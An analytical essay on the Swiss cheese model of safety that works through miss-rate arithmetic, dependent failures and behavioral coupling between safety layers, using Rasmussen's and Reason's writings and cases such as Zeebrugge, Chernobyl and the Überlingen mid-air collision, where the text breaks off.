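# Behavioral coupling between safety layers: a critique of the Swiss cheese model

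## The Swiss cheese model and the arithmetic of independent layers

The Swiss cheese model illustrates how accidents happen in systems with several safeguards. Each slice of cheese stands for a safeguard, each hole stands for a weakness in it, and an accident can happen only when holes line up through every slice. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the model between the late 1980s and 2000. It has become one of the most popular models in safety work and is used in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It belongs to a broader engineering strategy called defense in depth, which protects a system with several layers so that no single failure causes harm. A layer can be any safeguard, from an automatic shutdown to a second signature.

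Critics of the Swiss cheese model argue that layers run by people, organizations or learning systems may change when other layers are present. If so, an added layer may not multiply safety in the way people often take the model to imply. A nurse who knows that a pharmacist has already checked a dose may look at it less closely, and the pharmacist may also be less careful, knowing that the nurse will look. Behavioral coupling is a change in how one layer performs because the people who run it know of or rely on another layer, or because the system itself responds to or relies on one. Simple arithmetic shows how much coupling would cancel the benefit of a second layer or make two layers less safe than one.

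### Slices, holes and the path of an accident

AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an explanation for clinicians from a US government health agency, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. One slice is the convention for telling left from right on X-ray films. Another is a protocol for marking the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet. A third is a protocol under which staff review the record and check the mark in the operating room. Any one of these can fail without hurting anyone, because a wrong-side operation requires all of them to fail for the same patient.

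In *Human error*, a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*, Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips, lapses, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a surgeon forgetting to mark the site. Their effect is immediate and usually short-lived. Latent conditions, such as an operating schedule that leaves no time for marking, come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and may lie dormant for years. Some make errors more likely, as understaffing and fatigue do. Others leave lasting gaps in the defenses, such as alarms that nobody trusts or procedures that nobody can follow. Reason added that the decision behind a latent condition need not have been a mistake.

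In this model, an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them to reach a victim. The holes are fixed in the drawing, but Reason wrote that real ones keep opening, shutting and moving.

### From planes to cheese

The drawing went through several versions, and the early ones looked less like a row of barriers. Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), reconstructed the history partly from conversations with Reason. Reason had spent two years in medical school, and in the 1980s he compared hidden organizational weaknesses to "resident pathogens" that cause disease only in combination with other factors. The graphic form came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer well versed in defense in depth. The two men sketched it on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Reason recalled, "John started to draw overlapping planes, and I put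 in the holes."

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) contained a published version of the model with five planes: decision makers, line management, preconditions (such as skilled staff and reliable equipment), productive activities and defenses. Only the last plane was protective. Poor decisions at the top passed down through the other planes and took a new form in each, so a badly run training department might show up later as high workload or ignorance of a hazard. Rob Lee, then head of the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in Canberra, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. In 2000, Reason simplified the drawing for medical readers, who knew less about this kind of research than people in aviation or nuclear power, and made every slice a barrier.

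That simplification affects how readers approach the arithmetic. In the 1990 diagram, a weakness in one plane helps to cause weaknesses in the next, so the planes depend on one another. In the 2000 figure, the slices look alike, each has its own holes, and no line connects them, so readers can easily see them as a series of separate chances to stop a hazard. Reason had also written in 1990 that in a highly protected system the probability of an isolated action penetrating all the defenses is "vanishingly small." He meant only a single act, and his next sentence said that accidents need several causes in combination, but a hurried reader could take the claim as a general statement about stacked barriers.

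It is unclear how many people draw that conclusion from the picture alone. In 2005 Perneger showed the figure, without text, to health professionals who felt comfortable with the model. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, most of these professionals thought fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier as an improvement. The multiplication is more explicit in practical advice about checking.

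### Multiplying miss rates

A layer's miss rate is the share of the hazards reaching it that it fails to stop. Suppose two people check medication orders for errors, and each, working alone and carefully, misses 10%. That figure is realistic, since Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) puts the error rate of a supervisor checking someone else's work at possibly 10% or higher. Of 1,000 errors, 100 get past the first checker. If the second misses 10% of those, 10 get past both, so adding the second checker cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1%.

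Hospital guidance contains the same calculation. *Réduire le risque d'incidents ou d'accidents liés à la médication* (2005), a bulletin from ISMP Canada, a nonprofit that collects reports of medication errors, cites the finding that people who check others' work discover about 95% of errors. In its example, a process goes wrong 5% of the time, and an independent check cuts the chance of an accident to 5% of 5%, or 1 in 400. *Independent Double Checks* (2019), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States, applies the same method to an error rate of 10% and arrives at 0.5%. Experiments described in Pharmacy Times (2003) support the 95% figure. Researchers planted errors in simulated pharmacy orders and medication carts, and independent checkers found 93% to 97% of them.

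All of these sums rest on independence, the property that one layer's failure does not change the probability that another fails. The rule that holds in every case is slightly different:

**pair's miss rate = first layer's miss rate × second layer's conditional miss rate**

The conditional miss rate is the second layer's miss rate on the hazards that the first layer missed. If the layers are independent, this equals the second layer's miss rate on hazards in general, and the formula becomes 10% × 10%. Without independence, the two rates can differ widely. A third layer adds a third factor, its miss rate on hazards that the first two missed, and each further layer adds another factor in the same way.

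Testing the second checker on a random sample of errors measures its ordinary miss rate, but the formula requires its conditional miss rate, the share it misses of the errors the first checker has already missed. The two rates can differ even when the checkers have never met. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 errors come from a confusing drug label and the other 900 are random slips, and that each checker misses 64% of the label errors and 4% of the slips. Each then misses 64 + 36 = 100 errors, the same 10% as before. But the 100 errors left for the second checker are now mostly label errors. That checker misses about 41 of the 64 label errors and one or two of the 36 slips, so the pair misses about 4.2% of all errors, roughly four times the 1% that simple multiplication predicts. ISMP makes the same distinction, noting that a second person will rarely repeat a dose miscalculation but can be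 misled by the same badly designed package.

The studies that ISMP lists also show how much the result depends on the assumed catch rate. The 95% figure comes from pharmacy checks. In a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, a second nurse caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist, and 80% with one that prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity. A 15% catch rate would reduce a 10% error rate to 8.5% instead of 0.5%.

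Dependence can also help a pair catch more errors than two independent checks would. Douglass and colleagues (2018), whose simulated sepsis case is on the same list, found that single checks caught 54% of wrong-vial errors and double checks caught all of them. Two independent checks at 54% would have caught about 79%. Perhaps the nurses noticed different things, or perhaps working in pairs made each of them more careful. The catch rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

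### Three kinds of dependence

Reliability engineers call failures dependent when the probability that they all occur is not the product of their separate probabilities, a definition reproduced by SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society. This definition covers several quite different mechanisms, which need to be distinguished to determine whether a layer can do harm.

The most familiar is a shared cause. Engineers speak of common-cause failure when several layers fail through one cause, such as a fire, a flood or a loss of outside power. The confusing label is one example. Another is the emergency operation that AHRQ PSNet describes, in which the patient arrives unconscious, the surgeon has never met them, and a hurried technologist hangs the film backwards, so all three protections against wrong-side surgery fail at once. The same page describes poor work schedules and weak teamwork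 as so widespread that many slices in health care already have their holes aligned. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Common causes of failure* reports a similar warning about machines in ISO 12489, an international reliability standard. In theory, if each of N similar devices fails with probability p and any one of them is enough, the whole set fails with probability p to the power N. Six devices that each fail one time in ten would then fail together one time in a million. In practice, according to the standard, engineers cannot keep lowering the probability of failure just by adding devices.

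Layers may also be linked physically or functionally, so that the state of one directly alters another. In a lecture on dependent failures, Zio (2025) gives the examples of a cooling system whose breakdown lets the temperature rise until a set of sensors fails, and a system that functions only if a different one has failed. Components that share an electrical supply are a borderline case between this kind of link and a shared cause, since losing the supply stops them all. None of these dependencies requires anyone to know or believe anything about the other layer.

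Behavioral coupling works through that knowledge. The reasons ISMP found for failed double checks include excessive trust in the colleague whose work is under review and diffusion of responsibility, in which staff assume that someone else will catch any mistake. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a double check, and three quarters preferred to do the check together.

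A dependence can involve a person without being behavioral in this sense. Zio lists an operator who misreads a situation and switches off a safety system as an example of a "human interaction" dependence. This resembles a shared cause, because one misdiagnosis defeats two protections, the operator's judgment and the equipment. It would be behavioral coupling if the operator had switched the system off because a backup was available.

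A thought experiment in which the second checker is removed, and the first one knows it, helps to tell the mechanisms apart. The first checker's miss rate stays at 10% if the two had only a confusing label in common, but falls if the first had been relying on the second.

### When a second layer does harm

Suppose first that each checker misses 10% of errors, whatever the other does. The errors that get past both checkers are a subset of those that get past the first, so the pair can never miss more than 10%. At best, the second checker catches every error the first one misses, and the pair misses nothing. At worst, the second checker misses all the same errors, so the pair still misses 10% and the second check adds no safety. When miss rates are fixed, correlation can therefore make a second layer useless but not harmful.

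The standard tools for human error stay within these limits. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method that analysts developed for nuclear plants, adjusts the failure probability of a later action according to the influence of an earlier one. As Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, explain, it does so at five levels, each with its own equation. Applied to two checkers who each miss 10%, the equations give these results:

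| Level of dependence | Conditional miss rate, if the checker's own rate is N | With N = 10% | Pair misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Even with complete dependence, the hospital is no worse off than it was with one checker. The equations adjust only the later action's probability of failure, so they can't represent a first checker who relaxes because a second will follow.

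If the miss rates themselves can rise, two checkers can miss more than one careful checker would. Suppose each checker relaxes, counting on the other, and misses 30%, but their misses are otherwise independent. The pair then misses 30% × 30% = 9%, which is barely better than the 10% of one careful checker and nine times the 1% in the original calculation. If each misses 40%, the pair misses 16%, and patients would be safer with a single checker who knew that nobody else would look. The pair matches the single careful checker when each misses about 32%, the square root of 0.10.

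Each checker must therefore become roughly three times as likely to miss an error before the second one does net harm. That is a large increase, and the required multiple is higher when the lone checker is better. For one who misses 5% of errors, the break-even rate is about 22%, more than four times the starting rate. For one who misses 25%, it is 50%, only twice the starting rate, so adding a layer can more easily do net harm when the checkers are already unreliable.

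Relaxation by only one checker is less dangerous. If the second checker still misses only 10% of the errors that reach it, the first would have to catch nothing before the pair did as badly as one careful person. Using two checkers does harm only if both relax, or if one relaxes while the other is weak on the errors that get through. The second case matters because coupling and shared causes can act together. If each checker relaxes to a 20% miss rate and confusing labels raise the second checker's conditional miss rate to 50%, the pair misses 20% × 50% = 10% of errors, the same as one careful checker. Relaxation to 20% alone, with independent misses, would give 4%, and a 50% conditional miss rate behind a careful first checker would give 5%.

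Adding layers raises the miss rate that each checker can reach before the stack does no better than a single checker. For three checkers, this break-even rate is about 46%. If three independent checkers all relax until each misses 40% of errors, together they miss 6.4%, so adding the third offsets the harm from adding the second, provided that it does not make everyone relax further. Whether a long stack of checks helps depends on how fast attention falls as the stack grows. ISMP advises hospitals to place a few independent checks at the most vulnerable points because using too many works less well, and it cites lack of time as a recurring reason why checks fail.

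An added layer can also cause harm without changing any layer's miss rate. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the push for more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and warned that the extra guards could increase the risk they were there to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires* (2007), retells Sagan's example of aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that every engine stops, but more likely that at least one catches fire and brings the aircraft down. Each added guard is likewise one more person whom terrorists might recruit. Li and Thimbleby (2014) used a similar idea in their "hot cheese" model for medicine, in which the layers are active and more defenses may cause more hazards. The guarantee that adding a layer with a fixed miss rate cannot do harm therefore holds only if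 the layer brings no new hazards.

Ghaffarzadegan put Sagan's mechanisms into a computer simulation in which the strength of a guard force is the number of guards multiplied by the effectiveness of each. Infiltration made security fall as the force grew. "Social shirking," in which guards do less because they expect others to act, wasted part of the added strength and worsened the effect of infiltration, but the simulation did not show shirking alone making security fall as guards were added. Similarly, in the two-checker calculation, mild relaxation reduces the gain, and only severe relaxation reverses it. The simulation relies on assumed relationships, so it cannot show how much real guards shirk.

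Testing each checker alone cannot supply that number either. Suppose two people each miss 10% when tested separately, knowing that nobody else is checking, but 40% each when they work as a pair. Multiplying their separate miss rates predicts that the pair will miss 1%, but it will miss 16%. To find the difference, a researcher has to measure both checkers while they work together and know it.

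## Early doubts about defense in depth: Rasmussen and Reason before 2000

Researchers doubted that layered defenses would stay strong before the Swiss cheese model existed. Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial safety at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, made the most detailed argument. Larouzee and Le Coze describe how freely ideas circulated among safety researchers in the 1980s, when Reason was closely involved in debates with Rasmussen and with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that safety devices add to the complexity that causes accidents. In October 1988, Rasmussen, Reason and John Wreathall contributed papers to a workshop at the World Bank. Reason's paper was about resident pathogens. Rasmussen and Batstone (1989), in *Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?*, summarized Rasmussen's paper as emphasizing that safety could degrade systematically because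 people and organizations learn and adapt. The contributors circulated their papers before the meeting, so Reason had access to this argument while he was still developing his model.

### Faults that nobody notices

Rasmussen's *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, undated but with references up to late 1987, begins with the case for layers. Large chemical and nuclear plants can do enormous damage, so designers add barriers, protective functions and standby equipment. Rasmussen accepted that these make major losses very unlikely, provided the faults are causally independent.

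He objected that such a system often gives no visible response to a single fault. He observed that people are extremely reliable when they can see the effects of their slips at once and correct them, which is how drivers get through rush hour in Paris. A maintenance worker who leaves a valve shut on a standby pump gets no such signal, because the main pump is still running. The fault stays in the system, and others may accumulate before anyone checks.

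How long a fault lasts matters a great deal. Suppose staff accidentally leave each of two safeguards disabled about once a year. If they notice within a week, each safeguard is out of action about 2% of the time, and both are out together for roughly three hours a year. If they take six months to notice, each is out half the time, and both are out together for about three months a year. In both cases, staff make the same number of errors, and the errors in one safeguard are independent of those in the other.

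Rasmussen concluded that shortening the duration of hidden errors would improve safety more than making them rarer. In this example, halving their duration helps exactly as much as halving their number, so his advice depends on duration being easier to cut. That seems plausible when a fault has lasted for months only because nobody checked.

One safety layer can weaken another by hiding its faults, even when nobody consciously relies on the first. If managers removed one safeguard without telling staff, faults in the other would start to have visible effects, and staff would fix them sooner. By contrast, a checker who relies on a colleague becomes more careful only after learning that the colleague has gone.

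Rasmussen then added the pressure to save money and effort to his explanation. Workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and companies look for cheaper ones. Both judge by what they can see, and in a layered system the savings are much easier to see than the lost protection. Skipping a test saves an hour, and the plant keeps running as before. Rasmussen wrote that analyses of industrial accidents typically found a gradual erosion of separate precautions, until one more violation or one failed component was enough to cause an accident. Because the same pressures affect every precaution, several can erode over the same years.

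This erosion also undermines the calculations behind the layers. Plants used probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of individual parts and people, mainly to win approval for a design. Rasmussen argued that the assumptions in such an analysis are conditions for safe operation, which the plant must keep checking for as long as it runs. If it doesn't, the risk estimate obtained by multiplying the layers' miss rates may no longer apply to the plant.

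In 1986 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, had proposed using a nuclear plant's availability, the share of time it is able to run, as an indirect index of its safety. Rasmussen was also unconvinced by this substitute measure. He replied that high availability is necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a plant with several disabled safeguards can run smoothly for years. He noted that separate safety departments face a similar difficulty, because successful ones produce no visible results and are the first to suffer when the organization looks for savings.

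The phrase "defense-in-depth fallacy" goes back at least to this paper, which has a section titled "The Fallacy of the Defence in Depth Philosophy." The short phrase omits an important condition: Rasmussen called the practice a fallacy "unless special management precautions are taken." He wanted computer tools that would warn managers when they had violated a condition for safe operation and show how much margin remained. He did not propose removing layers. He thought organizations could not and should not stop adapting, and that working close to a limit everyone could see might even cost less than working "blind" behind fixed and overcautious margins.

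### Drift toward the boundary

Ten years later, Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described the process as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance. An organization that crosses the last boundary may have an accident. Inside the space, people keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules.

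Two pressures give these variations a direction. Management pushes for efficiency, away from economic failure, and workers tend toward the least effort, away from overload. Together, these pressures move normal practice toward the boundary of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns push the other way and can preserve a margin, but only while they continue.

Having several defenses makes that boundary hard to find. When one person violates one defense, nothing visible happens, and how far that person can safely go depends on what other people have done to the other defenses. The same shortcut might be harmless one day and fatal the next because another department changed its practice in between. Rasmussen concluded that, where cost pressure dominates, defenses "are likely to degenerate systematically through time." He thought that if an extra safety measure had removed the immediate cause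 of an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later.

Rasmussen cited court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as evidence that accidents come from this kind of migration rather than from a coincidence of independent failures. The cases make his account believable, but all ended in disaster, and investigators of a healthy plant would probably find eroded precautions too. Rasmussen observed that workers never follow rules to the letter, so anyone looking back from an accident can easily find someone who broke one. To show that drift causes accidents, a researcher would need to compare organizations that drifted with similar ones that did not. The diagram also has no units, so it cannot predict how quickly a given defense will wear down.

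Rasmussen also came close to describing behavioral coupling in the same 1997 paper, in a passage about safety improvements. Designers can widen the margin between normal operation and loss of control, but he expected people to adapt and use up the new margin. He gave radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. If the redesign also makes the loss of control more abrupt, or leaves less room to recover, the change may reduce safety. In this account, people change their behavior because of a protective measure, but Rasmussen wrote about margins in general and did not analyze what happens when the margin is another person or another barrier.

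### Zeebrugge

In March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger and vehicle ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Reason, in his 1990 paper for the Royal Society, called the open doors an oversight by an overworked and undermanned crew under pressure from managers to keep to a tight schedule for docking at Dover. The ship was also low at the bow because of an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities.

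Rasmussen drew a tree of the earlier decisions that had contributed to the accident. Some reduced the ship's stability. The shipyard added equipment, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and the people responsible for passengers let too many aboard. Others shaped how the crew left port. These included the design of the berths at Calais and Zeebrugge, the transfer of the ship to the Zeebrugge route, the company's standing orders, time pressure from management and the crew's working patterns.

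Each decision could seem acceptable to the person who made it. A passenger manager who allowed extra people on board reduced the ship's stability, which would matter most if the ship took on water. A scheduler who shortened the time in port made it more likely that someone would leave the doors open, which was more dangerous in a less stable ship. Rasmussen argued that neither could see how much protection was left, because that depended on choices in other departments. An analyst can easily map the possible combinations after an accident, he wrote, but people making daily decisions very likely "will not see the wood for the trees."

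Zeebrugge therefore shows how defenses can weaken together when the people responsible for them know little about one another's choices. That alone is not behavioral coupling, and the tree contains no evidence that the passenger manager accepted extra people in the belief that the crew would close the doors. The manager may have assumed, without saying so, that the rest of the ship was in order, but cost pressure and ignorance are enough to explain everything in the tree.

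Rasmussen found a similar pattern among the institutions that were supposed to check the shipowners. Drawing on accidents to supertankers and vehicle ferries, he argued that competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had neutralized both the insurers and the national administrations. Shipowners also influenced the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them. A single slump could weaken several outside checks at once, which makes it a common cause in the engineers' sense, though it acted through the behavior of institutions instead of equipment.

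### Reason's qualifications in 1990

Reason published both his book *Human Error* and the Royal Society paper in 1990. The paper's position was already far from the view that each added barrier multiplies safety. He described the growth of safety devices as "an enormous engineering achievement" that carried a penalty. Elaborate defenses made a system opaque to the people who controlled it, and computers left many operators with little to do except watch. He thought the greatest remaining dangers came from hidden failures that slowly accumulated in organizations and management, and that more engineering fixes could not solve them.

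His main figures came from the nuclear industry, where an analysis of 180 reports of significant events in 1983 and 1984 had identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers. Two other studies, one of them by Rasmussen, found that the most common human problem was leaving out a necessary step. A layered system would hide this kind of omission. However, the figures do not show that the layers caused the omissions, since workers might skip as many steps in a plant with fewer safeguards and discover the results sooner.

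Reason also noted that complex, opaque systems contain more hidden failures, but that fewer failures are probably enough to cause an accident in simpler systems, because they have fewer defenses. Adding a layer could therefore add hidden failures while also raising the number needed to cause an accident. Reason did not estimate which effect is larger, and the answer presumably varies with the layer.

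The paper's discussion of managers comes closer to the later critique. Managers get quick, clear feedback about production, but feedback about safety is intermittent and often deceptive. They may blame a bad safety record on careless operators, and Reason wrote that they frequently strengthen this view by listing the safety devices and safe practices already in place. On this account, having some layers makes managers less willing to repair others, which is behavioral coupling at the level of management. Reason gave the point only a sentence and did not tie it to a particular accident.

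Reason's proposed remedy resembled Rasmussen's. Most companies collected reports of accidents and injuries, which came only after the harm was done. Reason wanted companies to learn about poor decisions and departmental weaknesses before these combined with other problems, and he noted that channels for such feedback rarely existed. He cited a Swedish study in which the quality of a company's safety information was the second-best factor for distinguishing safe companies from unsafe ones, after top management's concern for safety. If hidden faults are the main problem, better information could restore much of the protection the layers are supposed to provide.

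The paper also gives an example of people making a system safer by responding to one another. A research group led by Todd La Porte had studied air traffic control and other organizations with very few serious failures. When one controller had unusually many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gathered round, watched for dangerous situations and pointed to them, mostly without speaking. They left once the load had eased. The colleagues began checking because the controller was under strain, so the two checks were not independent, but the dependence between them made the aircraft safer.

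### Moving holes and a shared culture

Reason's remark that real holes keep moving predates his 2000 article. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) wrote that the gaps "are in continuous flux" and that those from front-line errors move the most. Even when the holes move, the chance that two layers both miss is still the product of their average miss rates, as long as the layers get better and worse at unrelated times.

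Multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates how many errors get past all of them when the layers tend to fail at the same time. Two checkers might each miss 5% of errors on nine days out of ten and 55% on the tenth, an average of 10%. Together they miss 1% of errors if their bad days are unrelated, but about 3.3% if their bad days coincide.

Reason thought the most likely cause of layers worsening together was safety culture, the shared values and beliefs that shape how people deal with danger. The defenses of a large system are spread through the whole organization, so only something equally widespread can weaken all of them. "Only culture can affect all the 'cheese slices,'" he wrote. A poor culture leads to more errors and rule violations at the front line, and to more lasting weaknesses from bad maintenance or training. He thought its worst effect was that people leave known gaps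 open. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, for example, managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds in their Singapore office's dealings were unaccounted for. The group treasurer later admitted that balancing the books should have been the highest priority, but that something else had always seemed more pressing.

Culture can even ruin a physical barrier. In the late nineteenth century, Britain's Royal Navy was at peace with every major power, and a captain's promotion depended largely on how brightly his ship shone. Crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and filed and polished them until they gleamed but were no longer watertight. They did this because the navy rewarded appearance, not because they had come to trust some other protection against flooding.

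Reason (1997) used airlines as evidence that culture matters in practice. Carriers around the world flew similar aircraft and trained their staff to similar standards, which makes them useful to compare. In 1995, a passenger's chance of being on a flight with a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 11 million at the safest airlines to 1 in 260,000 at the worst, a 42-fold difference. But airlines also differ in wealth and in the airports and weather they face, so culture cannot explain the whole difference.

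The word "only" is also too strong, because a deep budget cut or a shared computer system can reach every part of an organization too. The shipping slump Rasmussen described even weakened layers outside the companies. Reason would have counted some of this as culture, since he included time pressure, cost-cutting and the pursuit of commercial advantage among its driving forces. This broader meaning makes the claim easier to defend but less precise. With either meaning, culture is a shared cause rather than a form of behavioral coupling.

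### Layers that make it easy not to be afraid

In the 1998 paper, Reason went further and called defenses in depth "a mixed blessing." They greatly reduce the chance of a bad accident, but they also distance operators from the hazards and make the system harder to understand, a point for which he cited Rasmussen. Because accidents are also rare, people find it very easy not to be afraid. Miners and construction workers may have worse equipment and brutal working conditions, but the danger is in front of them, and they seldom disregard it for long.

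This argument involves a loop in which good layers prevent accidents, the lack of accidents makes people less afraid, and people who are less afraid let the layers decay. The last step fits Reason's view that a poor safety culture begins with a failure to understand and fear the hazards. A poor culture can have many causes, but the layers themselves start this loop. It is the clearest example in Reason's 1990s work of defenses changing the behavior that other defenses depend on.

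He did not suggest that the loop usually cancels the benefit of an added layer, and some figures in the same paper suggest that the benefit can be large. The figures cover accidents in which a crew loses track of its position and flies into the ground. About half of these accidents involved the less than 3% of the world's aircraft that had no ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets too close to terrain. The accident rate per aircraft was therefore more than 30 times higher without the alarm than with it. The unequipped aircraft may also have been older or have flown more dangerous routes, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the alarm. Still, such a large difference would be unlikely if crews had relied on the alarm so heavily that it did them no good.

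Reason's main example of people who were not afraid was the staff of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, where a reactor exploded in April 1986 during a test meant to make it safer. If the plant lost outside power, the backup diesel generators would need some minutes to start, and the engineers wanted to know whether the still-spinning turbine could power the cooling pumps until then. Other stations had declined to run such a test because it meant bypassing safety systems. Chernobyl had already tried it with the safety systems on and failed to get a sustained current. The plan for the new attempt included switching off the emergency core cooling system.

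Early in the test, an operator error let the reactor's power fall to a level at which this type of reactor could run away. The operators carried on, and in the half hour before the explosions they disabled one safety system after another, hoping to complete the test. Reason traced their confidence to several sources. The Soviet authorities had kept nuclear accidents secret even from people in the industry, the staff had recently won an award for producing the most electricity, and their jobs had very high status. One plant manager told the chief investigator that a nuclear plant was only a big samovar, a Russian tea urn.

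These details do not fit the loop very well. Reason wrote that the Chernobyl staff "had never learned to be afraid," whereas people made complacent by layers would once have been wary and then relaxed. Secrecy and prestige are enough to explain the staff's attitude. The operators removed protections that stood in the way of the test, and one misjudgment defeated many layers. Reason does not say that they switched off one system because they were counting on the next. In 1990 he had used Chernobyl as an example of a broader pattern in which operators disable defenses to achieve goals that seem sensible at the time.

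### Defenses that are dangerous in themselves

In his 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason devoted a chapter to dangerous defenses. It opens with the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, in a passage that SAFTENG's *Safety thought of the week defenses can be dangerous* reproduces. French knights wore plate armor that could stop most weapons but was so heavy that a knight who fell from his horse struggled to stand up in the mud. English archers brought down many of the horses, and lightly equipped foot soldiers killed the helpless riders. Thousands of French soldiers died, compared with about 100 on the English side. Reason concluded that a defense against one hazard can expose its users to another, which neither they nor its designers may have foreseen.

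In the story, the defense itself creates the hazard, like the extra aircraft engine that can catch fire. The armor was heavy no matter how cautious the knight wearing it was. The story does not show knights becoming reckless because they trusted their armor. According to the passage, they understood the threat from the longbows and had planned to avoid it by attacking the English flanks, but woods on both sides of the field forced them together in the middle.

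Reason generalized the idea in his essay *Safety paradoxes and safety culture* (2000). One of its four paradoxes is that measures meant to make a system safer can also destroy it. Another concerns managers who try to make work safer by making it more uniform. *A Critique of Pure Reason*, a blog essay about how safety professionals misread him, quotes Reason's reply that people's "moment-to-moment adaptations and adjustments" also keep a changing system safe. On this view, a layer of strict procedures may weaken the layer formed by skilled people who can improvise by limiting what those people may do, even if nobody becomes less careful.

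### Whether one layer changes because another exists

By 2000, Reason had granted much of what later critics would say against the model. He had written that the holes move, that a shared culture can open them in every slice, and that defenses can create new dangers. Rasmussen had shown how layers hide faults and how people use up safety margins. Both men also described how people change their behavior in response to protection, Rasmussen in his remarks on radar and brakes and Reason in his account of people who lose their fear.

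Neither Rasmussen nor Reason spelled out the case in which a person takes less care at one layer because they expect another specific layer to catch the mistake. In most of their examples, the defenses as a group affect people's general alertness or their ability to see faults. More frequent tests may solve the problem of hidden faults, but they will not help when one checker relies on another. In that case, the designer has to change what each checker knows or is responsible for. Neither man measured how much people relax, so readers cannot tell from their texts whether the effect is mild or large enough to make two layers worse than one.

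Busby and Hughes (2003) described this kind of coupling plainly a few years later in *Effects that Defeat Risk Reducing Measures*, a study of oil drilling. They examined 50 accident reports, identified 116 barriers that had existed or should have, and worked out what had undermined 112 of them. They found that some barriers limited their own effectiveness by changing what operators did. In one case, a designer had added an automatic cut-off in case an operator forgot to stop filling a tank. The operator saw the device and reasoned that it was safe to walk away and do something else.

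The designer and the operator agreed on how the cut-off worked but disagreed on its purpose. Busby and Hughes wrote that designers see redundancy as protection, while operators see a chance to save effort or spend it elsewhere. They also noted that devices like the cut-off are typically not reliable enough to do the job alone. If an attentive operator forgets to stop one filling in 1,000 and the cut-off fails once in 100, the designer expects one overflow in 100,000 fillings. If the operator walks away, one filling in 100 overflows, ten times as often as with an attentive operator and no cut-off.

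Those rates are an illustration, since the accident reports contain no such figures. Every case in the sample had ended badly, and Busby and Hughes acknowledged that the people who wrote the reports may have been biased about causes and that barriers usually work. Some of their other examples involve no second layer. Designers had made a watertight door move slowly so that nobody would get trapped, and people in a hurry opened it only partway, which left them less time to get through before it closed on them. They were responding to the door itself, whereas the operator who left the tank was relying on one safeguard to replace another.

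## The Überlingen collision of 2002 and Reason's reassessment of his model

Late in the evening of July 1, 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany, despite several safeguards meant to keep them apart. One was a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels, and the other was a Tupolev 154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, 69 of them in the Tupolev. Investigators could compare cockpit recordings, flight data, radar and radio messages second by second, so the case shows in unusual detail how safety layers affected one another.

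*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's aircraft accident bureau (BFU), gives two immediate causes. The air traffic controller noticed too late that the aircraft were converging. The Tupolev's crew then obeyed his instruction to descend, and kept descending after the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, advised them to climb.

### One controller and a night of maintenance

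Swiss controllers in Zurich handled this part of German airspace. Two of them were on the night shift, each with an assistant. Officially, one controller planned ahead, comparing flight plans with the radar picture and looking for aircraft that would cross too close together, while the other gave instructions by radio. At about 21:15 universal time (23:15 local time), one of the two controllers went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance. Controllers normally came back from these breaks in the morning, when traffic picked up. No official procedure allowed the breaks, but controllers had taken them for years, and management knew about and tolerated the practice.

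The remaining controller now had both jobs, along with some of the supervisor's duties. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus into the nearby Friedrichshafen airport. Neither controller had known about the Airbus when the second controller left. The Airbus used a different radio frequency, so the remaining controller had to move back and forth between two workstations.

Technicians were working on the control system that night because the company was redrawing the sectors of the upper airspace. By 21:18 they had put the workstations into a fallback radar mode. In this mode, the system no longer matched radar targets with flight plans automatically and could not display the conflict alert, a warning that two aircraft are on course to pass too close. A few minutes later they disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighboring control centers. The backup telephone system had a defect, and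 the controller lost time trying to call Friedrichshafen on it.

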